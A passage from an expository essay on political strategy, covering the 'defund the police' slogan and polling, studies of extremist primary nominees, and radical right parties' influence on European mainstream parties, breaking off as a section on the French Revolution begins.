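The later dates are more plausible than 1870. According to an essay on abolition in The New York Review of Books, slavery in the New World was productive and profitable, so slaveholders had no financial reason to give it up. Even 1888, when Brazil abolished slavery, may be too early, because Brazil acted after the United States had already done so. But gradual laws would have reduced the number of people in bondage over time. The calculation also leaves out civilian deaths, the wounded, and the decades of violence and segregation that Black Southerners suffered after 1865.

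A tally of this kind does not settle who was to blame. Enslaved people had a right to freedom in 1831, whatever their owners might do in response. The secessionists chose to break up the country over an election they had lost, before the new government had freed anyone. Garrison was a pacifist who had wanted the free states to leave the Union peacefully, though he supported the war once it came. But anyone deciding in 1831 whether to make Garrison's demand would still have had to guess how slaveholders would respond, even if the slaveholders alone were to blame for that response.

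## "Defund the police" and extreme candidates in American elections

On 25 May 2020 Derek Chauvin, a white police officer in Minneapolis, killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck. Protests spread to all fifty states, and the killing made the slogan "defund the police" famous. A couple of months earlier, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Defund the Police*, it would have seemed ridiculous for a moderator to ask the Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported defunding the police. By mid-June governors, columnists and President Trump were arguing about it. Pollsters were asking Americans about the slogan within three weeks of the killing, whereas nobody polled them about abolition in the 1830s.

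### What people meant by the slogan

The demand began with people who wanted to abolish the police. WNYC Studios' *Why Activists Are Demanding Cities Defund Police* traces it to a 1998 conference of 3,500 academics and activists who opposed prisons. In June 2020 the organiser Mariame Kaba wrote a New York Times article headed "Yes, We Mean Literally Abolish the Police". Many other protesters only wanted cities to move some police money to social workers, housing and mental health care. Eaglin (2021), in *To 'Defund' the Police*, distinguishes four policies that the demand could support and says confusion about it was widespread.

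Eaglin also writes that activists used the phrase as a "discursive tactic" to draw attention to how government treats Black people in general. Other supporters described similar aims. Zach Norris (2020), who ran the Ella Baker Center, a Californian group campaigning against mass imprisonment, wanted to shift the conversation about public safety away from police and punishment. In *Defund the Police*, Gara LaMarche (2020) wrote that social movements push the Overton window open. The columnist Clarence Page thought the window was opening so wide that some overdue reform "just might slip through".

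These writers were mostly explaining a slogan that protesters had already taken up. In *Mapping the Emergence of the Demand to Defund Police on Twitter*, Rao analysed tweets from 2013 to 2020 and found that a few radical early users set off the demand's largely decentralised spread. No strategist chose it, but the contrast effect does not depend on intent.

Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, reacted much as supporters of the strategy would hope. He said that people calling to defund the police wanted "fundamental, basic change" and that they were right. That June he signed laws that banned chokeholds and opened police disciplinary records to the public. Reformers had sought both measures for years. But he also faced huge protests about a killing that millions had watched on video, and he might have signed the same laws even if nobody had called for defunding the police.

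### Polls on the slogan and on the reforms

Americans liked most of the reforms proposed that summer but disliked the slogan. *64% of Americans oppose 'defund the police' movement, key goals* (Karson, 2020) reported an ABC News/Ipsos poll in which 34% backed the movement. In June and early July, Pew Research Center (2020) and Gallup asked about specific reforms.

| Proposal | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|
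| Stop officers with several incidents of abuse from serving | 98% | Gallup |
| Train police in nonviolent alternatives to deadly force | 92% | Pew Research Center |
| Set up a federal database of officers accused of misconduct | 90% | Pew Research Center |
| Ban chokeholds | about 75% | Pew Research Center |
| End the stopping and frisking of pedestrians | 74% | Gallup |
| Move money from police budgets to social programmes | 47% | Gallup |
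| "Defund the police" | 34% | Karson |
| Abolish police departments | 15% | Gallup |

The wording seems to have reduced support for the demand. The Week's *Fewer than a third of Americans support 'defunding' the police* describes a HuffPost poll in which people favoured spending less on their local police and more on social services by 44% to 41%, but fewer than a third supported "defunding the police". Black Americans opposed defunding by 20 points in the HuffPost poll, yet 70% of Black respondents to a Gallup survey wanted to move money from police budgets to social programmes.

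A better slogan would not have solved the whole problem, because 60% of respondents in the ABC News poll opposed even moving money from the police to other services. CNN's *Plurality of Americans favor spending on police at current levels* (2020) reported that when Pew asked people about police spending in their own area, 42% wanted to keep it about the same, 31% wanted more and 25% wanted less.

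Milder reforms were extremely popular when the slogan was most prominent, so it evidently had not discredited them with the public. Contrast with abolition doesn't explain much of their popularity either. Like Simonovits, Gallup listed an extreme policy alongside moderate ones, but it did not give anyone a list without abolition for comparison. A proposal with 98% support also has almost no room to gain more.

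### Budgets, Minneapolis and Congress

*How Florida Republicans are "defunding the police"* (Legum, 2026) reports that only a few major cities cut police funding during the pandemic, that the cuts were temporary, and that most cities increased funding. National spending on police rose in every year of Joe Biden's presidency.

Compromise offers from officials did not always satisfy the people demanding change. In the summer of 2020, New York City proposed cutting $1 billion from its police department. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing congresswoman from the city, replied that "defunding police means defunding police" and did not mean "budget tricks or funny math", according to Axios' *How AOC is rewriting her own "Woke 1" history* (2026). She had some reason for suspicion, because part of the cut came from moving costs to other departments.

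The backlash was clearer in Texas. Austin voted in August 2020 to cut its police budget by about a third, partly by moving some functions out of the department. The next year the state passed a law penalising large cities that cut their police budgets, and Austin restored the money.

In June 2020 nine members of the Minneapolis city council promised to dismantle the police department. Biden won more than 80% of the city's vote that year, but in November 2021 voters rejected, by 56% to 44%, a proposal to replace the police department with a department of public safety and remove the minimum number of officers from the city's charter. Two years later Minneapolis accepted a court-enforced programme of police reform, but this is hard to credit to the failed proposal because it came from a state investigation into discrimination that began a week after Floyd's death.

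The popular reforms did badly in Congress. The House passed the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act in 2020 and again in 2021. It would have restricted chokeholds, created a national misconduct register and made it easier to sue officers. Democrats needed Republican votes to get it through the Senate, but talks collapsed in September 2021. Tim Scott, the chief Republican negotiator, said that Democrats wanted to withhold money from police departments that did not comply, which he likened to defunding the police. The largest police union and the main association of police chiefs, both of which had taken part in the talks, said that no draft had proposed defunding.

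Scott's complaint resembles opponents' earlier claim that the public option would lead to single payer. The slogan gave him a convenient reason to refuse, but he might have refused anyway, since the parties had already spent more than a year disagreeing about lawsuits against officers. Biden set up a misconduct database for federal officers by executive order in 2022, and Trump revoked the order in 2025.

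### The slogan and the rise in homicide

Homicides in the United States rose by nearly 30% in 2020, the largest one-year increase on record, and opponents of the slogan often blamed it for the rise. But the steep rise began at the end of May 2020, before cities had adopted smaller police budgets, and it also occurred in places that were spending more on police, so budget cuts can't explain most of it. Some researchers suspect that officers made fewer stops after the protests, or that fewer people were willing to help the police. A video of an officer killing a man could have caused both, even without the slogan.

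The rise in homicides also makes it difficult to tell how the slogan affected opinion. When Pew repeated its question about local police spending in September 2021, the share who wanted more had risen from 31% to 47%, and the share who wanted less had fallen from 25% to 15%. This shift is a backlash only if the slogan caused it, and people who hear that murders are increasing will probably want more police whatever activists demand.

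But the rise in homicide does not explain why people disliked the slogan to begin with, since 64% opposed it in early June 2020, before most could have known about the rise. It also does not explain why politicians still avoided the slogan in 2026, when crime was historically low. *Making Meaning of Crime in the 2026 Midterm Primaries* (Tashman, Rahman and Raim, 2026) cites a July 2026 poll in which only 3% of registered voters named crime as the country's most important problem. The article, from a group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, also says that no wing of the Democratic Party still pushes "defund the police".

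In August 2026, Ocasio-Cortez explained her past support for defunding the police by saying that "there was a huge opening of the Overton window" during the pandemic, according to the Washington Examiner's *AOC blames 2020 lockdown 'rhetoric' for past 'defund the police' support*. If the window did open that far, it had largely closed again by then, and most of the reforms it was supposed to make possible never became federal law.

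### When an extreme candidate barely wins a primary

The 2020 case has no comparison group, but elections to the House of Representatives provide hundreds. Voters in each party choose their candidate in a primary, and the winners run against each other in the general election. Districts that choose extreme candidates differ in many ways from districts that choose moderates, so comparing all of them would be misleading.

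*What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (Hall, 2015) compares districts where the more extreme candidate barely won the primary with districts where that candidate barely lost. Luck plays a large part in who wins when the margin is only a few votes, so later differences between the two sets of districts should be due to the nominee. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

Hall used donors to estimate how extreme each candidate was, so that he could include candidates who had never voted in Congress. A candidate whose donors also gave to very liberal members of Congress counted as very liberal. Among candidates who went on to win, these scores had a correlation of 0.90 with their later voting records. Much of that reflects the gap between the parties, and within each party the correlation was about 0.6. Of the primaries between 1980 and 2010 for which he had scores,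 Hall kept the half in which the two leading candidates were furthest apart, which left 252.

Nominating the extreme candidate reduced the party's share of the general-election vote by 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the statistical model, and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 53 points. The damage was greatest where no incumbent was running. In safe districts, where the party normally won at least 60% of the presidential vote, the chance of winning fell by only about 8 points, and that drop could be due to random variation.

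The effect on later votes in Congress is the most relevant to activists who care about policy. Political scientists score roll-call votes on a scale from about −1, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. In competitive districts, nominating an extreme Republican moved the seat's later votes 0.31 to 0.69 points in the liberal direction. For comparison, the middle members of the two parties were 1.07 points apart in the Congress that met in 2011. Nominating an extreme Democrat moved the seat's later votes 0.11 to 0.25 points in the conservative direction, though those estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

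### How losing a seat moves policy the other way

Suppose an extreme Democrat would take the liberal side in 95 of every 100 votes in Congress, a moderate Democrat in 75 and a Republican in 10. If the moderate has a 60% chance of winning the seat, liberals can expect 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 10, or 49 votes. By Hall's middle estimate, running the extreme candidate instead would lower the party's chance by 37 percentage points, to 23%. Liberals could then expect 0.23 × 95 + 0.77 × 10, or about 30 votes. The extreme candidate would be the better choice only if she had at least a 46% chance of winning.

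The result reverses in a safe seat. If the moderate would win 95% of the time and the extreme candidate 87%, liberals can expect about 72 votes if they nominate the moderate and 84 if they nominate the extreme candidate. Activists who want extreme members of Congress therefore do less harm to their own cause in safe seats.

A losing candidate might still shift the debate. When Christine O'Donnell, a candidate of the conservative Tea Party movement, lost a Senate race in Delaware in 2010, she declared that "this is just the beginning". Her campaign might have motivated supporters for the next election, or frightened the winner into adopting some of her views. Hall looked for such effects in House seats and found the opposite. Parties that had nominated the extreme candidate were still less likely to hold the seat eight years later, probably because sitting members are hard to defeat. The seat's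 votes in Congress also stayed on the other side. Extreme nominees may influence the winner somewhat, but in competitive districts any such influence was much too small to make up for losing the seat.

*Seeing Like a District*, a reanalysis of Hall's study, stresses that his method measures the effect of choosing an extreme candidate over a more moderate one, which is not quite the same as the effect of extreme views. Extreme candidates might also be less experienced or worse at campaigning, and voters might be punishing them for that. The distinction hardly matters to a party choosing between two candidates, but it does matter to a candidate wondering whether to change her policies.

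### A smaller penalty

More recent work has found a smaller penalty, and Hall has revised his own estimates. In *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'* (2025), Hall and Thompson withdrew much of a related study of elections from 2006 to 2014. Adam Bonica, another political scientist, had alerted them that the districts where extreme candidates barely won their primaries had already been 6 to 12 percentage points worse for the party in the previous presidential election. There were too few close primaries for chance to even out the differences.

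They did not find the same imbalance in earlier elections. When they adjusted for the presidential vote in a larger sample from 1980 to 2012, the loss was 4 to 5 points of vote share, about half of Hall's original figure. They also warn that the method needs so much data that it can't show whether the penalty has changed recently.

Other methods suggest that the electoral advantage of moderation has shrunk. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) reviews three studies. The first found that a typical difference in moderation was worth about 1.6 points of vote share in state legislative elections, and that the effect halved between 2000 and 2020. The second found that House incumbents still gained from moderation, but that the benefit to their challengers had declined over time. The third used surveys of more than 250,000 people and found that voters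 were more likely to turn out for their party's candidate if they saw that candidate as more extreme. Strong party loyalty would explain some of this, because people who will never vote for the other party have little opportunity to punish an extreme nominee.

Broockman and Kalla (2026), in *Should Moving to the Middle Win Candidates Votes?*, propose another reason why the average benefit is small. They showed 6,000 people pairs of imaginary presidential candidates with randomly assigned policy positions. Candidates gained votes by moving towards the other party on issues where their own party's position was unpopular, but gained nothing or lost votes where a majority already agreed with their party. Morris (2026), in *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation*, reports that moving to the middle improved a candidate's vote margin by one to two points, averaged over the issues.

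When a candidate loses one point of vote share to her opponent, the margin between them shifts by two points. Hall and Thompson's 4 to 5 points of vote share therefore equal 8 to 10 points of margin, several times the new estimate. The two estimates are not exactly comparable, though, because Broockman and Kalla changed only a candidate's positions, while Hall and Thompson compared whole candidates.

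The size of the penalty can change which candidate does more for the cause. If election margins typically miss the forecast by about eight points, the recent penalty of two points of margin would reduce a 60% chance of winning to about 50%. In the earlier example, liberals could then expect 53 votes from the extreme Democrat, compared with 49 from the moderate. The historical penalty of nine points would reduce her chance to about 19% and the expected votes to 26, so she would do less for the cause than the moderate. These estimates count only the votes that one member casts. The majority party also decides which bills the House considers, so losing a seat that decides the majority could hurt the cause far more.

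### The dispute over what one or two points are worth

Morris, a polling analyst, thinks an effect this small makes general advice to moderate practically useless. Participants in the experiment knew every candidate's positions, and he expects the effect in a real campaign to be half as large or smaller. From his own analysis of election results, he estimated that more moderate Democrats had an advantage of 1 to 1.5 points of margin, with an uncertainty range from a 10-point gain to an 8-point loss.

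Yglesias replies in Boston Review that campaign professionals regard one or two points as enormous. Their view is reasonable in a close contest for control of Congress, and candidates can advertise moderation at no cost. I would not expect an individual candidate to notice the benefit, but a party running hundreds of candidates might gain a few seats. That assumes the average is right, but Morris's range leaves this in doubt.

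Some of the disagreement is about statistics. Noahpinion's *Moderation is good for its own sake* reports that Split Ticket estimated a benefit from moderation of about four points, while Morris estimated one. According to The Argument, critics of a similar analysis by The New York Times objected that it had not adjusted for incumbency and fundraising. Moderates are more often well-funded incumbents, so leaving these factors out can exaggerate the value of moderation. But adjusting for them can understate it if moderation helped candidates raise money or become incumbents.

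Broockman, quoted in WelcomeStack's *New Research on How Moderation Works*, says the average hides "enormous variation" between people and issues. Suppose moderating on policing gains a candidate four points and moderating on health care loses her two. The average is a gain of one, but she can gain all four points by moderating only on policing. WelcomeStack, which favours moderation, gives the example of Jared Golden, a Democrat from a Maine district that Trump won by ten points. In nine seconds of one advertisement, Golden disagreed with his party on four unpopular positions, including defunding the police. His win doesn't prove the advertisement worked, but he chose the kind of issue on which the experiment suggests moderation should help.

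A position's popularity can also change. Bruenig (2026), in *Yglesias, Israel, and Moderation*, points out that American polls were generally favourable to Israel soon after the attacks of October 2023 and then reversed. Democrats who followed the early polls ended up holding a position that voters came to dislike, which he calls a "defund the police" type of problem. A politician who takes an unpopular position early may look sensible later, but nobody can tell in advance which unpopular positions will gain support.

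The midterm elections of November 2026 did not settle the argument. Democrats won both houses of Congress with moderate and left-wing candidates, and both wings claimed the credit, according to *Democrats are divided over what midterm victory means* (Cameron, 2026). The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Moderate Democrats Increase Their Clout* (2026), reported that moderates had overwhelmingly paved the way. Jacobin's *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026) argues that moderates did not do meaningfully better than the left. They could both be right if moderates ran in most of the competitive seats, because moderates would then supply most of the gains even if left-wing candidates could have won the same seats.

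### Candidates and activists

Hall's results apply to people who run for office. Activists have no seat to lose and may change public opinion over a longer period than one election, so the results do not show that they should moderate their demands.

Activists can still lose their allies votes. In June 2020, Trump accused Biden of wanting to defund the police, although Biden did not. Broockman (2025) concluded from a study of 27 districts that most voters assume candidates hold their party's typical positions. A moderate in a close district may therefore lose votes over demands she has never made. Democrats won the presidency in November 2020 but lost about a dozen House seats, and several Democratic politicians blamed the slogan. Barack Obama warned against "snappy slogans" that put voters off (Mother Jones, *The Change We Need*). These critics may have been right, but nobody has separated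 the slogan's effect from everything else in that election, and losing candidates have a reason to blame activists.

The New Republic suggests a division of labour in which movements make unpopular ideas popular and politicians campaign on ideas that are already popular. This is harder to maintain when activists or local politicians later seek higher office. Francesca Hong called for abolishing the police in 2020, before she ran statewide. She had dropped the position by the time she sought the Democratic nomination for governor of Wisconsin in 2026, but her old posts, including one about cancelling Thanksgiving, remained an issue throughout the campaign, and she lost by just under 4,000 votes. Abdul El-Sayed had also dropped his support for defunding the police, but he won in Michigan.

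## Radical right parties and the European mainstream

American candidates with extreme views usually have to win a primary inside one of two large parties. In much of Europe, politicians with such views can start their own party, and a few per cent of the vote is often enough to enter parliament. Radical right parties have done this in many European countries since the 1980s. They want much less immigration and oppose multiculturalism, the idea that immigrants should be free to keep their own customs. Many mainstream parties that compete with them have since taken a harder line on both.

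Voters may have turned against immigration first, which would have helped the radical right and moved the mainstream parties at the same time. That would make it look as if the radicals had pulled the mainstream towards them, even if they had not. Democratic Audit's *Radical right success and mainstream parties' anti-immigrant policy shifts* (2018) points out that two mainstream Dutch parties, the Christian Democratic CDA and the liberal VVD, began to politicise immigration in the 1990s, long before Pim Fortuyn's radical right party entered the Dutch parliament in 2002.

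### Just above and just below the threshold

A Greek party needs 3% of the national vote to enter parliament. A radical right party with 3.1% wins seats and one with 2.9% wins none, though public opinion is practically the same in both cases. If mainstream parties move further after the first result than after the second, the seats are probably the reason. *The Causal Effect of Radical Right Success on Mainstream Parties' Policy Positions* (Abou-Chadi and Krause, 2018) applies this idea to 23 European countries between 1980 and 2014, using the same regression discontinuity design that Hall used for close primaries.

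They measured how far each mainstream party's manifesto moved from one election to the next, and fitted this equation:

change in position = α + τD + β₁(x − c) + β₂(x − c)D

Here x is the radical party's vote share at the earlier election, c is the threshold, and D is 1 if the party entered parliament and 0 otherwise. The β terms let how far mainstream parties move vary with the radical vote, with a separate slope on each side of the threshold. The jump at the threshold is τ.

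The jump was 3.07 points towards what the paper calls cultural protectionism, about twice the standard deviation of the shifts in the sample. It was similar for mainstream left (3.0) and mainstream right (3.4) parties. For comparison, the VVD and the Dutch Labour Party were about 3 points apart in 2010.

The scale uses logarithms to compare a manifesto's statements against multiculturalism with its statements in favour. On the usual version of such a scale, a manifesto would move by about 3 points if it went from four sentences in favour and none against to one in favour and three against. So a party can move a long way on the scale by rewriting a few paragraphs.

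Several checks support the result. The researchers found no jump at made-up thresholds or in what parties wrote about the environment. They also found none in the manifestos for the election at which the radicals entered parliament, which parties had written before they knew the outcome. In countries with no legal threshold, the researchers had to estimate the vote share that gives a party an even chance of a seat. The jump was still 2.7 when they left these countries out.

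However, there is little evidence close to the threshold. The main estimate rests on 32 party shifts just above it and 214 just below, and some of those shifts come from the same election. For mainstream right parties, there were only 11 shifts just above the threshold, and the estimate varied from 3.4 to 8.0 depending on the curve the researchers fitted.

Attitudes to multiculturalism are also only a rough guide to immigration policy. Rafaela Dancygier and Yotam Margalit coded what manifestos said directly about immigration and found no evidence that mainstream parties had copied the radical right's position. The threshold study is therefore good evidence that seats changed what mainstream parties wrote about culture, but weaker evidence that they changed what those parties wrote about immigration.

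### Votes without seats in France

French elections help fill this gap because individual candidates publish their own manifestos. The radical right Front National and its allies rose from under 1% of the vote in parliamentary elections in 1981 to 15% in 1997, though the voting system usually left them with few seats or none. Edo, Renault and Valette analysed about 18,000 manifestos from 1968 to 1997 to see how rival candidates responded (*The Impact of the Far Right on Mainstream Politics*, 2025).

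They also had to separate the party's influence from local changes in opinion, so they used the places where Jean-Louis Tixier-Vignancour, a far-right candidate, had done well in the 1965 presidential election. Jean-Marie Le Pen, who later founded the Front National, directed his campaign, which gave the far right a foothold in those places. But Tixier-Vignancour campaigned against de Gaulle and Algerian independence and kept quiet about immigration. His voters might still have felt differently from other voters about immigrants from North Africa, but before the Front National's breakthrough, mainstream manifestos had followed similar trends in his strongholds and elsewhere.

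Each extra percentage point of far-right votes in a district raised the share of words about immigration in right-wing manifestos by 0.05 percentage points. The average share was only 0.3%, so this was an increase of about 17%. Right-wing candidates also became more negative about immigration and more often linked it to crime and the cost of welfare. Their positions on other issues did not change, and left-wing candidates did not respond.

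This evidence about immigration is stronger than the threshold study's, and it shows that a party can move its rivals by taking their votes, even if it wins few seats. It also suggests that the parties with the most to lose respond most, since the Front National mainly threatened the right. Tähtinen's study of Finland, which Edo and colleagues summarise, found more mixed results. When the radical right Finns Party gained seats in the national parliament, mainstream candidates' views converged on social and cultural issues, but the average distance between the Finns Party and the other parties in a municipality did not shrink.

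### Admitting to a radical right vote

Radical right parties can also change what their own supporters are willing to say. In normalisation, a view that people were ashamed to express becomes ordinary to express. This is hard to measure, because someone who hides an opinion looks the same in a survey as someone who does not hold it.

*Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* (Valentim, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing post-election surveys with official results. On average, the vote share that radical right parties received in surveys was roughly 80% of their official share. At that rate, if a party won 5% of the vote, only 4% of respondents would say they had voted for it. Respondents did not under-report their votes for other kinds of party.

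Valentim then used electoral thresholds in the same way as Abou-Chadi and Krause, with 80 results from 21 countries. When a radical right party narrowly entered parliament, the share of its voters who admitted in surveys to voting for it was 37 to 51 percentage points higher than when it narrowly missed. Surveys usually contain only a few dozen voters for a party this small, so the exact figure is uncertain. There was no similar effect for centre-right parties, which suggests that people were not just claiming to have backed a winner.

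The UK Independence Party (UKIP) wanted Britain to leave the European Union. After it entered the House of Commons, the share of its voters who admitted to voting for it rose by about 20 percentage points relative to the same share for the main parties.

Valentim found that the emboldening effect was smaller where the threshold for entering parliament was higher. If an election result emboldened people by showing them how many others agree with them, the effect should be larger there, since a party that clears 5% has revealed more supporters than one that clears 2%. The effect was also stronger among people interviewed longer after the election, so he thinks they gradually learned from the party's presence in parliament that its views had become acceptable.

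These people had voted for the party before it won any seats, so its success did not change their minds. But the Overton window had widened, in the looser sense of the range of views that people feel able to express.

### How voters can move apart while the average stays still

Some people respond to a radical party's success by shifting their own views in the opposite direction. Bischof and Wagner (2019), in *Do Voters Polarize When Radical Parties Enter Parliament?*, used a Dutch survey that questioned the same people before and after the May 2002 election. Fortuyn's party, founded only about three months before the election, became the second largest in parliament.

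Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 (extreme left) to 11 (extreme right). After the election, supporters of right-wing parties had on average moved further right and supporters of left-wing parties further left. The number of people at the midpoint fell from 929 to 805, and the paper's measure of distance from the centre rose by 7% to 8%. Bischof and Wagner attribute the rightward move to legitimisation, meaning that people who already held radical views felt freer to declare them, and the leftward move to backlash against those views.

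Fortuyn's assassination shortly before the election might have polarised people by itself, but people interviewed between the murder and the election were no more polarised than those interviewed before the murder. Across 17 European countries from 1973 to 2016, the spread of voters' positions also increased after a radical right party first entered parliament, by about half a standard deviation, or roughly 5% of the usual spread. The entry of Green parties had no equivalent effect.

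A poll's average alone would not show this. Suppose, for example, that 100 voters place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

| Position | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters before | 5 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| Voters after | 15 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 15 |

The average and median voter positions are both 5 before and after, but the average distance from the centre rises from 1.4 to 2.2. If each party adopts the average position of its own half of the electorate, the left-wing party moves from 3.6 to 2.8 and the right-wing party from 6.4 to 7.2. The radicals then get more of what they want than before if the right wins the next election, and less if the left wins.

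Parties split in a similar way in Swedish local politics. Grahn and Turnbull-Dugarte (2026), in *Does far-right legislative entry affect minority candidate diversity?*, compared towns where the radical right Sweden Democrats narrowly won their first council seat with towns where they narrowly missed. At the next election, right-wing parties increased the share of their candidates with an immigrant background by 1.1 percentage points where the Sweden Democrats had missed, but reduced it by about half a point where the Sweden Democrats had won a seat, a difference of 1.6 points. Left-wing parties raised their share by about 1 point more where the Sweden Democrats had won a seat than where they had missed.

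This fits badly with Abou-Chadi and Krause's finding that left and right moved in the same direction. Left-wing parties may have toughened their manifestos to keep some voters while recruiting more immigrant candidates to please others. Their response may also vary by issue. On defence, where radical right parties are often sceptical too, *Strengthening mainstream consensus* argues that left parties become more assertive to distinguish themselves.

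### Does accommodation win voters back?

Mainstream parties that adopt part of a radical rival's position, a strategy political scientists call accommodation, usually hope to win back lost voters. In *Does accommodation work?*, Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi (2022) examined whether this strategy succeeds, using 108 elections in Western Europe between 1976 and 2017. The radical right's vote share was no lower when mainstream parties moved towards its position on immigration.

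Surveys of individual voters in 70 of these elections show more switching between parties than the totals suggest. Parties that moved right on immigration both won more voters from the radical right and lost more to it. The losses tended to be larger, but the net effect was too small to distinguish from zero. By the 2010s, moving right on immigration was associated with a clear net loss to the radical right, which fits Le Pen's remark that voters "prefer the original to the copy". Parties also lost more voters if they copied the radical right's policies while refusing to work with it.

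The French evidence supports the opposite conclusion. As the Front National grew, the mainstream right lost fewer votes where its candidates wrote more about immigration or took a harder line on it. The two findings may both be right, because the French data stop in 1997 and an older theory holds that accommodation works best against a new party, before voters associate the issue with that party. Krause and colleagues found a small benefit of this kind in one of their many tests, but their other tests did not confirm it.

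Neither study can settle the question, because parties choose when to accommodate. A party already losing voters to the radicals has more reason to copy them, which would make the tactic look less effective than it is. French candidates may have talked most about immigration where they expected it to win votes, which would bias the result the other way. *Accommodating the Radical Right*, which describes an experiment in Denmark, Sweden, Spain and Germany, criticises the existing evidence on similar grounds.

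If accommodation usually fails, mainstream leaders have made a mistake that helps radical right parties, which keep their voters while their rivals adopt part of their programme. These parties may also benefit if voters take their views from the parties they support. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that mainstream parties that adopt anti-immigration rhetoric gradually shift public opinion towards restricting immigration.

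### Parties that govern together

Some mainstream parties have gone beyond copying the radical right and governed with its support. In 2002 the Dutch CDA and VVD formed a coalition with Fortuyn's party, which collapsed within months. *Mainstream Sell-Outs?* (Hjermitslev 2020) compared how the same voters placed the parties before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coalition made the CDA and VVD look about 0.08 more restrictive on asylum than they otherwise would have, or about half a point on the survey's seven-point scale. This change is relative to the opposition parties, which voters now saw as more permissive, while their view of the CDA and VVD had hardly moved.

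Voters did not see Fortuyn's party as more moderate after it joined the government and, if anything, placed it slightly further to the right. Marini (2026), in *Public perceptions of populist radical parties in government*, studied 29 elections in 20 European countries and also found no conclusive evidence that governing makes populist radical parties look more moderate.

The Dutch result for the CDA and VVD looks like an assimilation effect, whereas in the Israeli experiments a more extreme party made its neighbour look more centrist. One likely reason is that the Dutch parties were working together. A mainstream party that wants to benefit from contrast should probably avoid working with a more extreme one.

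Voters can come to like a radical party more without thinking it has become more moderate. In 13 Western European countries between 1996 and 2019, supporters of mainstream parties disliked radical right parties less when mainstream parties cooperated with them (Russo and Schulze Brock, 2026, *Mainstream partisans' affective response to (non) cooperation with populist radical right parties*). In a Dutch survey that followed the same people over time, respondents warmed to Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom when it began supporting a minority government in 2010, and cooled towards it again when the arrangement broke down.

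Cooperation with the radical right may also affect voters' views on immigration. In *From collaboration to convergence*, Santoso (2024) surveyed supporters of other parties in Denmark, Germany and Britain in 2019. Those who thought their own party cooperated more with the radical right were more opposed to non-Western immigration and to cultural diversity. However, each country was surveyed only once, and people who already opposed immigration may have been more likely to perceive such cooperation.

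### From manifestos to laws

The evidence that radical right parties changed the law from opposition is weaker than the evidence that they changed other parties' manifestos. France is a suggestive example. In 1993 Charles Pasqua, the interior minister, said the country should aim for "zero immigration", and a law bearing his name restricted access to citizenship and family reunification. The Front National had no seats in the National Assembly after that year's election. But Edo and colleagues could not test whether votes for the party had influenced the deputies who passed the law, because deputies on the same side almost always voted together.

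Berger (2025), in *New parties, new policies?*, examined immigration law in 11 Western European countries from 1985 to 2017, using a scale from 0 (open) to 100 (restrictive). Laws changed often, but the restrictive and liberal changes roughly cancelled out, leaving an average shift of only 0.02 points a year towards openness. Pressure from the radical right had no general effect on these laws. Berger measured this pressure by how much attention the parties' manifestos gave to immigration and how far the radical right's position was from its rivals'.

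He did find some influence under conservative governments. When the radical right's position was unusually far from the centre-right's, and manifestos paid little attention to immigration, his model predicted a restrictive change of about 2.3 points in a year. This only partly supports his theory, since he had expected the most restrictive laws when attention was also high.

The influence on border security and illegal immigration laws did not depend on having a conservative government. These laws became 0.44 points more restrictive a year on average. Berger describes this area as highly symbolic, so governments may have found it an easy place to show they were being tough. His data end in 2017 and cannot show whether laws have since caught up with what parties say.

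### Could advocacy without votes do the same?

Radical right parties that just missed the threshold for entering parliament had campaigned for much the same policies as those that just cleared it. If extreme demands moved mainstream parties simply by being part of the debate, the threshold should have made little difference. Mainstream parties seem to have moved mainly because they risked losing more votes to a rival that was now likely to survive.

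Suppose the mainstream right has 46% of the vote, the left 48% and the radical right 6%. A harder line on immigration would win back 4 points from the radicals and drive 1 point to the left, leaving the two large parties tied on 49%. Each voter who returns from the radicals adds one vote to the right's margin over the left, and each who crosses to the left takes away two, so a harder line helps the mainstream right against the left only if more than two voters return for each one who crosses. If a pressure group makes the same demand but runs no candidates, the mainstream right has no voters to win back and would only lose a point to the left by taking a harder line. Krause and colleagues' results suggest that party leaders overestimate how many voters will return, but they can act on that belief even if it is wrong.

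A radical right party can threaten a mainstream party without holding seats in the national parliament. David Cameron, Britain's Conservative prime minister, promised a referendum on leaving the European Union in January 2013, when UKIP had no members in the House of Commons but was attracting Conservative voters. Many of his own MPs also wanted a referendum, so UKIP was not the only source of pressure.

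Seats in parliament give a small party money, media attention and a way to threaten its rivals. A rich pressure group can buy some of these advantages without standing for election. Events other than elections can also reveal hidden support. *Norms of Democracy, Staged Democrats, and Supply of Exclusionary Ideology* studies Switzerland, where referendums show what citizens sincerely think, and argues that this information can expose people who only claim to oppose illiberal politicians. But a campaign still needs votes in a referendum, and a heavy defeat will reveal how few people agree with it.

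*How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms* (Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt, 2025) reports an experiment in which anti-immigrant statements weakened norms of tolerance more when they came from mainstream politicians than when similar ones came from the radical right. Valentim and colleagues think this is because mainstream politicians represent more people or have higher status. Statements from the radical right also provoked a backlash among left-wing participants, but similar statements from the mainstream right did not. This is a problem for Beautiful Trouble's advice to amplify the fringe, since advocates without votes may do better to persuade somebody respectable to make their case.

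## The French Revolution, 1789 to 1792: how the constitutional reformers lost control

Between 1789 and 1792, the centre of French political debate moved from limiting the king's powers to abolishing the monarchy, and one group of reformers after another lost control of the process. A modern European party that regrets copying a radical rival can try something else at the next election, but French politicians had no settled rules to rely on because they were still fighting over what the rules should be.

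Louis XVI's government was close to bankruptcy when he opened the Estates-General in May 1789. This assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners had last met in 1614. In June the commoners' deputies declared themselves the National Assembly and swore not to separate until France had a constitution. Hardly any of them wanted a republic, but they disagreed about how much power to leave the king.

### The groups and the moving middle

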